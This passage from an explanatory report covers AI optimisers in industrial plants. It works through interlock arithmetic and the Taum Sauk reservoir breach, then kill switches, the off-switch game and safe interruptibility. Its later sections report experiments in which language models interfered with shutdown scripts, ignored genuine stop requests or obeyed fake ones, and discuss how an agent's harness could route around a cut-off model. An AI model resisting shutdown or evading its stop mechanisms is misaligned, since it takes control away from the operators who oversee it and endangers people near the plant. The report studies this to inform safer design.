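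That is limited reassurance about accidents. The agents in PLCBench were trying to produce a particular result, but an agent that writes to a controller by mistake could do damage without producing any planned result. Even a brief effect can be enough, as the Olympic pipeline burst within minutes of a valve closing.

The confusion between test and live systems applies more directly to industrial plants. Engineers build plant simulators to resemble the real plant, often with the same names for pumps and valves, because a simulator that looks different is less useful for training and testing. If someone told an agent it was working on the simulator but gave it the address of the real plant, the agent would have few clues to the mistake, and the Claude incidents suggest that it might discount those clues.

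Recovery would be harder in an industrial plant. Railway can keep a deleted database for 48 hours so that the customer can restore it, but a controller that keeps a tank from overflowing cannot delay every command by two days, and operators cannot undo a release of solvent.

The lack of physical cases may be partly because few agents have had equipment to operate, but that is starting to change. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic was previewing a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, with research laboratories and advanced manufacturers as its first users.

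## Why safety interlocks fail

When a person, a controller or an AI agent sends a harmful command to a valve or pump, an interlock may be the only automatic device that can stop it in time. Somebody has to choose the limit at which the interlock acts, test the interlock and keep it switched on, and any of these steps can go wrong. Engineers rate an interlock by how often it is likely to fail when needed. That rating would not have revealed the main problem at the Taum Sauk reservoir in Missouri in 2005, where the backup interlock worked properly but hung higher than the top of part of the wall it was supposed to protect.

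### The arithmetic of failure on demand

A demand occurs when the process passes a safe limit and the interlock has to act. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the interlock doesn't act, and functional-safety standards grade interlocks by this number.

Most of that risk comes from hidden faults. A shut-off valve can stand open for years, and nobody will know that it has seized until someone tests it or the plant needs it. Suppose the valve seizes about once in 50 years, a rate λ of 0.02 a year, and the plant tests it once a year (T = 1) and repairs any fault. A seized valve then goes unnoticed for half a year on average, so

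PFD ≈ λT/2 = 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01,

or 1 in 100. Testing every five years instead would make it about 1 in 20. If nobody ever tests the valve, there is an 18% chance that it has already seized after ten years.

Adding a second trip should help a great deal. If each trip fails 1 time in 100, either one can stop the process, and they fail independently, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But a technician may set both wrongly on the same afternoon, or both may sense the same pipe, as the two regulators at Winthrop Avenue did. Engineers allow for such common-cause failures with a factor β, the share of failures that disable both trips at once. If p is the chance that one trip fails and β is 10%,

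PFD = βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 1.1 in 1,000. This is 11 times worse than the independent figure, and shared failures account for more than nine-tenths of it. A third identical trip would barely help.

The wiring matters even more. If both trips must act to shut the system down, a failure of either one prevents the shutdown. The chance of this is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50, roughly twice that of a single trip failing.

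Engineers sometimes choose this arrangement because it prevents a single false alarm from stopping the plant. If each trip gives one false signal a year, a plant that stops on either signal has two needless shutdowns a year, while one that stops only when both trips signal has almost none. A common compromise is to install three trips and stop the plant when any two signal.

| Arrangement, with each trip failing 1 time in 100 | Independent failures | 10% of failures shared |
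|---|---|---|
| One trip | 1 in 100 | – |
| Two trips, either can stop the process | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| Two trips, both needed | 1 in 50 | 1 in 53 |
| Three trips, any two needed | 3 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 |

These calculations cover equipment that breaks. They don't cover a trip in good working order that someone has set at the wrong level.

### A reservoir with a foot to spare

The Taum Sauk plant, about 90 miles southwest of St Louis, stored energy by pumping water uphill at night, when electricity was cheap. Two pumps lifted the water from a lower reservoir to a basin on a flattened mountaintop. When demand rose, the water ran back down through the same machines and generated up to 450 megawatts. The power company AmerenUE ran the plant by remote control, with no staff on site at night and no cameras on the basin.

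A ring of dumped rock, topped by a ten-foot concrete wall, held the water in the upper basin at Taum Sauk. The basin had no spillway, so if the pumps ran too long, water would flow over the wall. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006) investigated the failure as an independent panel for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydroelectric dams in the US. They concluded in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* that a spillway able to carry the flow from both pumps would have prevented the breach.

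The rock had settled since 1963, and by 2004 the lowest part of the wall had sunk to 1,597.0 feet above sea level. AmerenUE's nominal full level was 1,596 feet. But the gauge board staff used to check this level had sunk about a foot with the wall, so the company believes the water had really been stopping at 1,595 feet.

In autumn 2004 AmerenUE lined the basin to reduce leaks, replaced the instruments and painted accurate level marks on the liner. It kept 1,596 feet as the full level, so correcting the marks raised the real water level by a foot. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) confirms that the minimum margin fell from two feet to one.

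The plant also used to have a much larger margin in winter. Before the liner was installed, its normal winter setting stopped the second pump at 1,589 feet, but in early 2005 the plant was filling the basin to about 1,596 feet.

### Level sensors that moved

The old instruments had been anchored to the concrete face of the basin. AmerenUE did not want to put bolt holes through its new liner, so it hung three pressure sensors inside a plastic pipe on the slope. Two steel cables, attached only at the top and bottom of the basin, held the pipe in place.

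Each sensor measured the pressure of the water above it. The control system converted that pressure into a depth and added the depth to the sensor's assumed elevation of 1,500 feet. For example, 96 feet of water above a sensor gave a reading of 1,596 feet.

The investigators think the flow from the pumps pushed the pipe about. Its fittings came loose and it bowed sideways, which pulled the sensors upwards because their cables were fixed at the top. A sensor that rises three feet has three feet less water above it, so the control system calculates a level three feet too low.

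Having three sensors did not help, because AmerenUE had tied their cables together and hung them at the same height in the same pipe, so any movement of the pipe could move all three. Averaging their readings reduces the effect of an electrical fault in one sensor, but it does not remove an error that all three share.

By December 2005 the pump controls were set to stop the first pump at 1,592 feet and the second at 1,594, with a further stop for both at 1,594.2 and an emergency trip at 1,596.5. All four used the same average water-level reading, according to Siemens' *Taum Sauk Project Report* (2006), an analysis for lawyers representing AmerenUE's parent company, Ameren. If that average was several feet too low, all four would act too late. Siemens also found no hardwired circuit that could stop the pumps without the control software.

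AmerenUE had nearly three months' warning. On 25 September 2005, as the remains of Hurricane Rita passed over, workers saw water pouring over the reservoir wall. Two days later, the plant superintendent climbed on a vehicle and saw calm water within four inches of the top, while the controls showed a level of 1,596 feet. Staff removed one sensor from the average because its readings differed from the others, and added 0.4 feet to the new average.

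In early October AmerenUE found the bent pipe and understood that it made the readings too low, so it lowered the last pump's automatic stop from 1,596 to 1,594 feet. It had the materials for a repair by 23 November but had trouble booking a diver, and it kept filling the basin in the meantime.

The two-foot reduction would have been enough only if the error stayed below about three feet. A pressure gauge in the power house, on the pipe leading up to the basin, could have shown that the error was larger. It gave a rough reading of the water level when the pumps and turbines were idle. In early 2005 it had agreed closely with the basin's sensors, but on the morning of 13 December it read 4.2 feet higher than they did. With an error of that size, the automatic pump stop at 1,594 feet corresponded to a real level of 1,598.2 feet, above the lowest part of the wall.

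The pump controls did not use the power-house gauge. The gauge was less accurate than the basin's sensors, but an error of a foot or so would not have hidden a difference of four feet. Comparing the gauge with the sensors each day while the machines were idle could have revealed the problem before the last filling.

### Backup probes above the wall

AmerenUE had also installed two metal probes as a separate backup for high water. They hung near the top of the wall in their own pipe. Water reaching a probe completed an electrical circuit, which sent the plant a signal to stop the pumps. Unlike the pressure sensors, the probes did not depend on a calculated depth, and Hendron and colleagues called them a good second line of defence in concept.

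In November 2004 AmerenUE set the probes at 1,596.0 and 1,596.2 feet, and either one could stop the pumps. On 30 November the lower probe stopped a pump when the displayed level was only 1,595 feet. The next day, an engineer from a consulting firm added a one-minute delay to prevent intermittent trips and wrote in an email that he was raising the high-level probes to 1,596.5 feet.

In February 2005 the same engineer changed the program so that both high-level probes had to be wet before the pumps would stop. He had just made a similar change to a pair of low-level probes, and AmerenUE believes he did that to prevent false trips while the plant was generating. He said he changed the high-level pair for consistency. FERC's staff pointed out that this removed a layer of redundancy.

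By 30 September 2005 the probes were seven and four inches below the top of the wall beside them, at about 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 feet. This left a small margin at that section, where the top of the wall was at 1,598 feet, but 33 other sections were lower than the upper probe, the lowest by about eight inches.

An engineer came close to discovering this. In an email on 7 October, he noted that the water had been four inches below the top of the wall on 27 September, so it should have reached the lower probe. His reasoning was right for a level wall, but FERC's chronology suggests the superintendent may have been standing by the lowest section. If so, the water was at about 1,596.7 feet, nine inches below that probe. AmerenUE's survey had recorded the height of the lowest section 11 months earlier.

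| Elevation, feet | What was there |
|---|---|
| 1,598.0 | Top of the wall beside the probes |
| 1,597.7 | Upper probe, December 2005 |
| 1,597.4 | Lower probe, December 2005 |
| 1,597.0 | Lowest part of the wall |
| 1,596.2 | Upper probe as installed, November 2004 |
| 1,596.0 | Lower probe as installed; normal full level until October 2005 |
| 1,594.0 | Last pump's automatic stop, December 2005, by the faulty sensors |

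### The morning of 14 December

The first pump started at 10:33 p.m. on 13 December and the second 40 minutes later. Soon afterwards, the displayed level stopped rising for about 12 minutes, although the two pumps were raising the water by about ten feet an hour. According to the panel, the most logical explanation is that the sensors were moving up at about the same rate as the water. If so, this movement made the readings another two feet too low.

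One pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 a.m. An operator in the remote control centre stopped the other at 5:15, following instructions to stop it just before the automatic limit. The display showed 1,593.7 feet, but the real level had probably reached 1,597.4 to 1,597.7 feet. The panel estimated that water had been spilling over the lowest section since about 5:07.

The water fell ten feet from the top of the wall and washed away the rock at its base. Sections of the wall gave way, and the flow cut a gap about 700 feet wide in the embankment. The basin emptied within about 25 minutes, releasing 4,350 acre-feet, or about 1.4 billion gallons. The flow peaked at about 273,000 cubic feet per second.

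Staff at the control centre did not immediately recognise the emergency. The operator logged abnormal readings at 5:38 and called the superintendent at 5:40, a minute before someone called the county's emergency line about water on a highway.

The flood tore through Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park and destroyed the park superintendent's house. His family of five suffered injuries but nobody died, according to Courthouse News' *Missouri Blames AmerenUE For Reservoir Collapse*. The plant's lower reservoir held most of the water, and downstream in the town of Lesterville the river rose about two feet but stayed within its banks.

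The embankment made the overflow much more destructive. The upper reservoir at Cabin Creek, a Colorado pumped-storage plant from the same period, also had no spillway and also overflowed from excess pumping, but its dam survived. Its builders had used clean, compacted rock and a gentler outer slope. Taum Sauk's outer slope was steep, and its rock contained so much sand and finer material that the panel called it "dirty" rockfill. Mahoney reports in *FERC Response to the Taum Sauk Embankment Breach* that FERC adopted the panel's conclusions, which treat the instruments, the thin margin, the lack of visual checks and the missing spillway as primary causes and the weak embankment as a secondary one.

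FERC (2006) approved a settlement in which AmerenUE paid a civil penalty of $10 million and set aside another $5 million for improvements around the site. The penalty was the largest FERC had imposed in a hydroelectric case, according to Modern Power Systems. AmerenUE neither admitted nor denied the alleged violations. In a later settlement with the state of Missouri, the company agreed to compensation of up to $177.35 million, Ameren announced.

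### What each change to the probes cost

Some changes to the backup system were more harmful than others. With one pump running, the water rose about a foot every 15 minutes, which is enough to estimate when the probes would have stopped the pump under each arrangement. The times below assume still water and a pump that stops immediately.

| State of the backup system | When it would have stopped the pump |
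|---|---|
| As installed, either probe | 15 minutes before the overflow |
| With the one-minute delay | 14 minutes before |
| With the delay, and both probes needed | 11 minutes before |
| The same, with probes at 1,596.7 and 1,596.9 feet, as on a December 2004 drawing | About 20 seconds before |
| The same, with probes at their final heights | At least 11 minutes after |

The delay alone was harmless, since the water rose less than an inch in a minute. Requiring both probes took away another three minutes but still left plenty of time. Raising the probes used up the rest of the margin. With the probes at their final heights, even the original either-probe rule would not have stopped the pump until about six minutes after the overflow began, and the wall gave way after about eight.

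FERC's criticism of the rule that both probes had to trip is still sound, because the engineer who wrote it could not know which fault would come first. If one probe had been broken that night, the rule would have kept the interlock from working, however high the probes were mounted.

A plant can reach this point without anyone deciding to switch off a safety system. A false trip interrupts work immediately and everyone involved knows about it, while a weakened interlock has no visible effect until the plant needs it, which may be years later. A plant can require a signature and an expiry date for a bypass, the deliberate disabling of an interlock. At Taum Sauk the probes were still connected and apparently in service, so there was no bypass to sign or cancel. A written record of the margin left after each change would have been more useful than a bypass procedure.

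### The dispute over the raised probes

Nobody has publicly established who moved the probes to their final heights, when, or why. Hendron and colleagues received no documents or interview answers that explained the move. The consulting engineer could not recall why he had chosen a height of 1,596.5 feet in December 2004, and his firm could not explain the slightly different heights on its drawing. An AmerenUE vice-president doubted that the probes had ever hung at those intermediate heights, because the only tape marks on their cables were 18 inches apart, the distance between the original and final positions. Hendron and colleagues did not think the answer affected their account of the cause.

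Missouri's Highway Patrol investigated for a year and a half. According to Leonard (2007), the patrol reported that employees had in effect disabled the probes to keep the plant running at full capacity. The superintendent, Richard Cooper, told the patrol that people above and below him had questioned his decision to lower the water level in October 2005, because the lower level reduced the plant's output. Only a handful of people knew how to adjust the probes, and none admitted moving them.

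In a follow-up article, Leonard (2007) reported that the patrol had found no evidence of criminal wrongdoing. Missouri's attorney general brought no criminal charges, since the patrol had not identified a suspect.

AmerenUE denied that financial pressure had led its staff to compromise safety. Replying to a later investigation by Missouri's utility regulator, it blamed a series of errors, including poor communication between engineers and operators and a failure to recognise how serious the problems were. It pointed out that plant staff had the authority to shut Taum Sauk down and had consistently testified that money never came before safety. According to the Southeast Missourian, the regulator called the collapse avoidable in its report and blamed management problems.

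The order of events weakens part of the patrol's account. The probes were at their final heights by 30 September, before Cooper lowered the water level, so the complaints he described cannot be why someone raised the probes. He may have faced similar pressure earlier, and Leonard found in interviews that AmerenUE routinely filled the basin as high as possible.

The best evidence from the time is the email of 7 October, in which the engineer wrote that he thought the company had chosen the heights to prevent false trips, where ordinary waves stopped the pumps. This does not rule out a financial motive, because every false trip left the basin partly empty and reduced the electricity the plant could sell the next day.

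An employee removed the probes on the day of the collapse, before state inspectors could examine them. The head of the state's dam safety programme complained that investigators could no longer be certain how high the probes had been. The regulator's staff later concluded that nobody had tampered with evidence, but the figures for the probes' final heights come largely from AmerenUE's own measurements.

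### Tests that the probes passed

AmerenUE had properly tested the probes' response to water. In autumn 2004 its staff put them in water, first in a trial and then in the full basin, and confirmed that the stop signal reached the plant. A contractor lowered them into the water again in February 2005. After the collapse, investigators tested the system with cold and muddy water, ice on the probes and varying supply voltage, and it worked every time.

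All these tests checked whether a wet probe would stop a pump, but not whether the water would reach the probe before it reached the top of the wall. The chance that the raised probes would fail to prevent an overflow when needed was close to 100%, however reliable their parts were.

The 1-in-100 figures above can't represent this kind of error, because it does not occur at random and replacing the equipment would not remove it. Either of two checks would have found it: comparing the trip point with a survey of the whole wall, or filling the basin slowly under supervision and watching where the water went, as long as someone was ready to stop the pumps by hand.

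A second fault went undetected until after the collapse. On 16 September 2005, a programming error disconnected the probes from one of the two pumps. Siemens found that the program was looking up the wrong signal, possibly because of a spelling mistake. Nobody retested the system after the change, though a test of both pumps would probably have revealed the error.

It made no difference on 14 December, since the affected pump stopped first. That was partly luck, because operators could choose the order. If they had chosen the other pump to stop first, the last pump running would have had no protection from the probes, whatever their height.

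### More demands from an optimiser near the limit

Taum Sauk had no learned optimiser. Dispatchers decided when to pump based on electricity prices and the grid's needs, and conventional controllers stopped the pumps at fixed levels. But an optimiser would also have filled the basin to within a foot of its rim every night if its objective had rewarded stored energy and its only constraint had been a maximum level of 1,596 feet.

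An optimiser like this removes the margin that absorbs small errors. Suppose the real level of a hypothetical basin at the end of each filling differs from its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a foot. If the target is two feet below the trip point, the water will reach the trip about once in 86 years of daily filling. If an optimiser halves that margin by raising the target a foot, the water will reach the trip about every 44 days, so the trip will have to act more than 700 times as often.

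For rare demands, the accident rate is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. This overstates the danger when demands are frequent, because a hidden fault can cause only one accident before someone discovers it. With λ as the rate of hidden faults, D the number of demands a year and T the years between tests,

accidents per year = λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT))/(DT)].

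The seized valve from earlier, with λ = 0.02 and a test every year, gives these results:

| Demands on the valve | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| One in ten years | About 1,000 years |
| One a year | About 136 years |
| One a month | About 55 years |

At one demand a month, accidents happen almost as often as the valve seizes. Testing the valve once a year then prevents few accidents, because a demand will usually come before the next test. A trip that sticks at random 1 time in 100 would be worse still, causing an accident about every eight years.

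Frequent demands on an interlock also make bypassing it more tempting. A trip that stops production every few weeks seems like a nuisance even if every stop is justified, and staff may respond by adding a delay to the trip or moving its limit.

If designers penalise a learned controller for each trip during training, it learns to keep the sensor reading below the trip limit, which keeps the process safe only while the sensor reads correctly. A controller trained this way on a basin like Taum Sauk's would have received no penalty on 14 December, because the probes never tripped the pumps.

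## Why stop switches and manual override come too late

When an interlock does not act, as at Taum Sauk, the remaining defence is usually a person who presses a stop button or takes over the plant by hand. The software equivalent, increasingly called a kill switch, stops a controller or cuts its access regardless of its programming. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told USA Today that inside one building this could mean "literally pulling a plug". But someone has to find the right plug in time, and some plants become more dangerous without power.

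### The time available

A stop prevents harm only if

detection + diagnosis + decision + actuation + process response < process safety time.

Diagnosis means finding out which equipment is responsible, and decision includes getting permission. Actuation means closing a valve or opening a breaker, and process response is the delay before the level or pressure stops moving. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, following an international safety standard, defines the process safety time as the time from the failure to the harm it causes if nobody intervenes, which includes the time the process takes to reach an alarm. Dearden's *Specifying SIF Response Time* (2022) measures from the trip point instead, because engineers may not be able to say when the original fault began.

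Suppose an optimiser wrongly opens the inlet of the five-metre solvent tank when the level is at three metres. The level rises ten centimetres a minute, so the tank will overflow after 20 minutes. An alarm with its own sensor sounds after ten minutes, when the level reaches four metres. The table gives invented times for three ways of responding.

| Minutes taken | Worker walks to a hand valve | Operator closes the valve from the control room | Operator has orders to close it at any high-level alarm |
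|---|---|---|---|
| Level reaches the alarm | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Operator notices | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Valve closes | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Level stops rising | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 21.5 | 19 | 12 |

The worker finishes a minute and a half too late, and the operator in the control room finishes with a minute to spare. If the optimiser opens a second inlet and the level rises twice as fast, the alarm sounds after five minutes and the tank overflows after ten. An operator who diagnoses the fault before acting now finishes after 14 minutes, four minutes too late. An operator with standing orders to act without diagnosing the fault first finishes after seven. Those orders will cause some needless stops, as a sensitive interlock does.

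Automatic trips are much faster but can slow with age, for instance because deposits make a valve stick. A common rule of thumb is that a trip should respond in less than half the time between the trip point and the harm. Dearden calculates that this allows for a response that slows by about 7% a year for ten years. At that rate, a valve that closes in 30 seconds when new would take about a minute after ten years.

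In the Merrimack Valley, the fire department received its first notification 19 minutes before technicians had shut the regulator station, so the harm began before the shutdown. Knight Capital began losing money almost at once, and lost an average of about $10 million a minute for the 45 minutes that the router ran. At that rate, it would have lost about $50 million even if it had stopped the router after five minutes.

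Diagnosis took up much of the time in both cases, and it can take even longer when the software's owner and the victim are different organisations. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later, according to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026). Hugging Face could act without a diagnosis because it only had to defend its own systems. OpenAI could have shut down the agents but did not yet know that they were responsible.

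People can also fail to use a switch that is in plain sight. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026 and whose shirt tightened round his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button beside them. He died ten days later. Companies may also have a financial reason to hesitate. Vermeer pointed out that shutting off a data centre stops all the work in it and exposes the company to claims from customers. A company that isn't liable for the damage an agent does when left running may never have a rational reason to press the switch.

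### When stopping does harm

Stopping a program does not cancel its last command. If an optimiser writes a setpoint of 5.5 metres for the five-metre tank, the control loop below it will go on filling the tank until it overflows, even if someone shuts down the optimiser a second later. The switch therefore also has to restore a safe setpoint. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly gives whoever controls an AI agent's environment the responsibility for reversing the agent's effects when necessary, as well as halting it.

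Some systems have no simple off position:

- On an electricity grid, supply has to match demand continuously, so disconnecting a power station can endanger the rest. Disconnections can also upset the voltage, as in the Iberian blackout.
- A nuclear reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the cooling has to continue.
- A waterworks that stops its pumps can supply hospitals and fire hydrants only from what is left in its tanks.

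Even where a plant can stop completely, the order of the steps matters. In a chemical reactor, operators might have to cut off the raw material first and keep the coolant and stirrer running until the reaction dies down. A switch that cut all power would stop the coolant too. Perez calls stopping in stages a sequenced shutdown, in contrast to the simple stop of an escalator. He notes that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to "come to a halt in a safe state", but that such rules rarely specify what counts as a safe state.

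A less drastic measure can avoid some of this harm. The Singapore Consensus recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down. On the solvent tank, an operator might freeze the optimiser's setpoints while the ordinary control loops keep running. This would work only if the frozen setpoints were safe and the loops themselves were not faulty.

A stop can also affect more people than intended. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, it did not restore access worldwide until 1 July. A plant that relied on either model would have needed another way to operate for nearly three weeks. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* quotes security suppliers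 who advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model and prepare a fallback for the important ones. These suppliers have products to sell, but the June withdrawal supports their advice.

### Taking over by hand

In many plants the fallback is a human operator, and safety engineers disagree about how far to rely on one. The *Functional Safety Podcast*, produced by the safety consultancy Kenexis, describes a long-running dispute in a standards committee over whether an alarm that prompts an operator to push a button is a safety instrumented function. Ed Marszal, Kenexis' president, says it is not, because there is no automatic loop. HSE does count the operator as part of a protective function, though a fallible part. On either view, a plant cannot rely on its operators as heavily as on a well-maintained automatic trip.

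In the accidents described earlier, the people who had to take over often lacked accurate information or working controls. The controller on the Olympic pipeline had lost remote control of a pump, and the operator at Taum Sauk had an inaccurate display. More skilful people might have done no better.

Operators could also lose skill through lack of practice, which would make takeovers slower still. Suppose an optimiser runs a plant for all but 20 hours a year, and ten operators share those hours equally. Each gets two hours of practice a year, probably in a planned test on a quiet day. In an emergency, the same operator has to run the plant while working out what the optimiser was doing and which readings are still reliable. The Olympic and Taum Sauk accidents are evidence of slow takeover but not of lost skill, because missing information and controls are enough to explain most of the delay.

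Office software has a similar gap. In a Kiteworks survey reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products and so benefits from alarming figures, but even half that share would leave many agents without a tested way to stop them.

### Why an optimiser might bypass its switch

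A PID controller can't prevent a stop, because its only output is a command to a valve. An agent with a command line or control over other software has more options, and bypassing the stop switch may score better than allowing someone to use it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this with a simple model. A machine is considering an action whose value to a person is uncertain. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the machine off. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −20. If the person knows which is true, the expected values are

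act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

switch off: 0

wait for the person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting is best because the person blocks the action only when it would do harm. Waiting scores 8 more than acting and 6 more than switching off, so the machine's incentive to leave the switch alone is 6, the smaller margin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the person always chooses correctly.

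The incentive to wait disappears when the machine is certain what an action is worth. If it is certain the action is worth +10, acting and waiting both score 10. If it also calculates a one-in-ten chance that the person will stop a good action, waiting scores only 9, and disabling the switch becomes the better choice. The same happens when an optimiser is fixed on a wrong objective. The action may really be worth −20, but the optimiser still calculates +10, so it scores a correct press of the switch as a loss.

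A machine with only a little doubt about an action may still take it without waiting for a person to decide. Suppose the machine calculates a 95% chance that the action is good, and the person makes the wrong choice one time in ten, the rate HSE assumes for operators. Acting at once scores 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5. Waiting scores 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45, so the machine scores slightly higher by acting at once. In the earlier case, with 60% confidence, waiting would still score 4.6 with the same fallible person.

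A flat error rate is cruder than the paper's model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes ignore its switch, and give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original assumptions as typically unrealistic, so it extends the model to any pattern of human error and any set of beliefs about the action's value.

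The game also leaves out the time spent waiting. If each minute of delay subtracts one point, waiting is worse than switching off when the person takes more than six minutes to answer, even in the 60% case. A machine designed to consult people therefore needs a safe default for when nobody answers in time.

No result yet shows whether training makes real systems resist human override or defer to it, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) acknowledges. The paper argues that an agent which treats its goal as settled will treat human override as a setback. It also sets out the researcher Paul Christiano's opposing argument that training which rewards deference could make deference stable.

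### Learning from being interrupted

An optimiser that keeps learning in service could also learn to avoid its operators. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time. When it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Outdoor work now averages 0.5, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner wanted to protect the robot from the rain but has taught it to neglect the more important job. A robot could learn to disable its stop button in the same way.

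Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if its choices eventually become the best ones for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both update an estimate of how much reward an action will bring:

Q-learning target: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa target: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), using the action actually taken.

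Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, a′ is the next action, Q is the estimated value and γ is the weight on future reward. When an operator forces the robot to stop, Sarsa includes the forced action in its estimate, so the interruption affects what it learns. Q-learning instead uses the best available action, whatever the operator forces the robot to do. Changing Sarsa slightly, so that it uses the action the robot would have chosen itself, makes it safely interruptible. Orseau and Armstrong could not say whether the same is possible for policy search, a family of methods that adjust the control rule directly.

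The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that it tries every action in every state infinitely often. A working plant can't meet these conditions, because a reactor that explodes does not return to normal operation, and nobody would let a controller try every valve setting when some could cause an explosion.

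The paper also assumes that the designers specified the correct reward. If they did not, safe interruptibility could prolong the harm, because the agent learns nothing from the interruption and returns to the wrong objective as soon as it ends. Repeated interruptions of the same optimiser are therefore a reason to check its objective.

### Whether language models stop when told

Language models can read a request to stop, and experimenters have tested whether they comply. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), the largest of the earlier studies, reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Partway through a list of maths problems, the models received a message warning that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown program so that they could finish the list.

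*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models resisted being shut down in 88 to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. When the user's message did tell them, the rate fell to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. The highest rate despite an explicit instruction was 97%. Models were less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions and is where a plant's engineers would probably put it.

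*Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, a paper from a Google DeepMind team, disputes that such results reveal a drive to survive. The team tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. Without any instruction about shutdown, the model complied at once in 7% of runs. It did so in 84% of runs when warned that it should comply, and in all 1,000 runs when told clearly that shutdown took priority over the maths. It still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. The team concluded that the model had been trying to finish its task under conflicting instructions, and called this a risk of accidents rather than evidence of a model with its own agenda.

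BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited*, a one-week replication with OpenAI's o4-mini, found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs and none in another 100 with the clarified instructions. With so few runs, the true rate with those instructions could still be up to about 3%.

Critics of the DeepMind team's reading replied that a model does not need a survival drive to be dangerous. A shutdown stops a model from finishing almost any task, so any goal can give it a reason to avoid shutdown, and developers can't write a special instruction for every case. The team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere. Thorstad, who is sceptical for other reasons, argues that the maths task involved no serious harm, that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and that one task is a weak basis for predicting catastrophe. The dispute matters less to someone running a plant, because an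 agent that keeps pumping will flood the site whether its orders were unclear or it was resisting shutdown.

More recent tests cover more situations and find lower rates of non-compliance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded programming work and gave each model a way to check the sender's digital signature. In 63,000 tests, seven models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of cases on three sets of tasks, and the worst result for a single model on one set was 11.7%. On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to comply just kept working, so a monitor that looked for open refusals would have missed most of these cases. One model, warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out.

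Without the signature check, the models could not tell real stop requests from fake ones. The least compliant, Qwen 3.8 27B, ignored 47.5% of genuine requests on one set of tasks, but it also ignored all 32 fake requests hidden in files. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests on those tasks but obeyed 26 of the 32 fakes. Plant engineers face the same choice between a trip that sometimes fails to act and one that stops the plant for no reason. With the signature check, most models ignored fewer genuine requests, but some kept working even after confirming that a request was genuine.

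Biyani and colleagues point out that they measured only the response to a request that had already arrived, so an agent that persuaded its operator never to send one would score perfectly. A failure rate of 3.6% is about 1 in 28, worse than the 1 in 100 for the shut-off valve in the previous section. The Singapore Consensus recommends building stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, so that they work whether or not the agent complies.

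### Cutting off one model

Several bills in the US Congress would require developers to be able to shut their models down. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that this might not stop an agent. An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that sends the model instructions and carries out its replies. The harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code, and if one company cuts off its model, the harness can send the same task to another company's. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop the agent.

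That may be true of an agent that has spread across many computers, but a plant has a smaller problem. Every command has to reach a physical controller before it can move a valve. If operators can withdraw permission to write to that controller, or unplug its network cable, they can stop the harness's commands whichever model it uses. But they have to know every route to the controller. A harness with access to a two-way link like the one at Hatch could keep sending commands after the operators cut the connection they knew about.

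## How learning optimisers are confined in working plants

Operators depend less on stopping an optimiser in time if they give it little authority to begin with. Companies have used learned software to control cooling systems, a distillation column and a gas-treatment unit without reporting an accident. In each case they kept the plant's existing safety functions and let the software act only within limits.

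### From advice to direct control at Google

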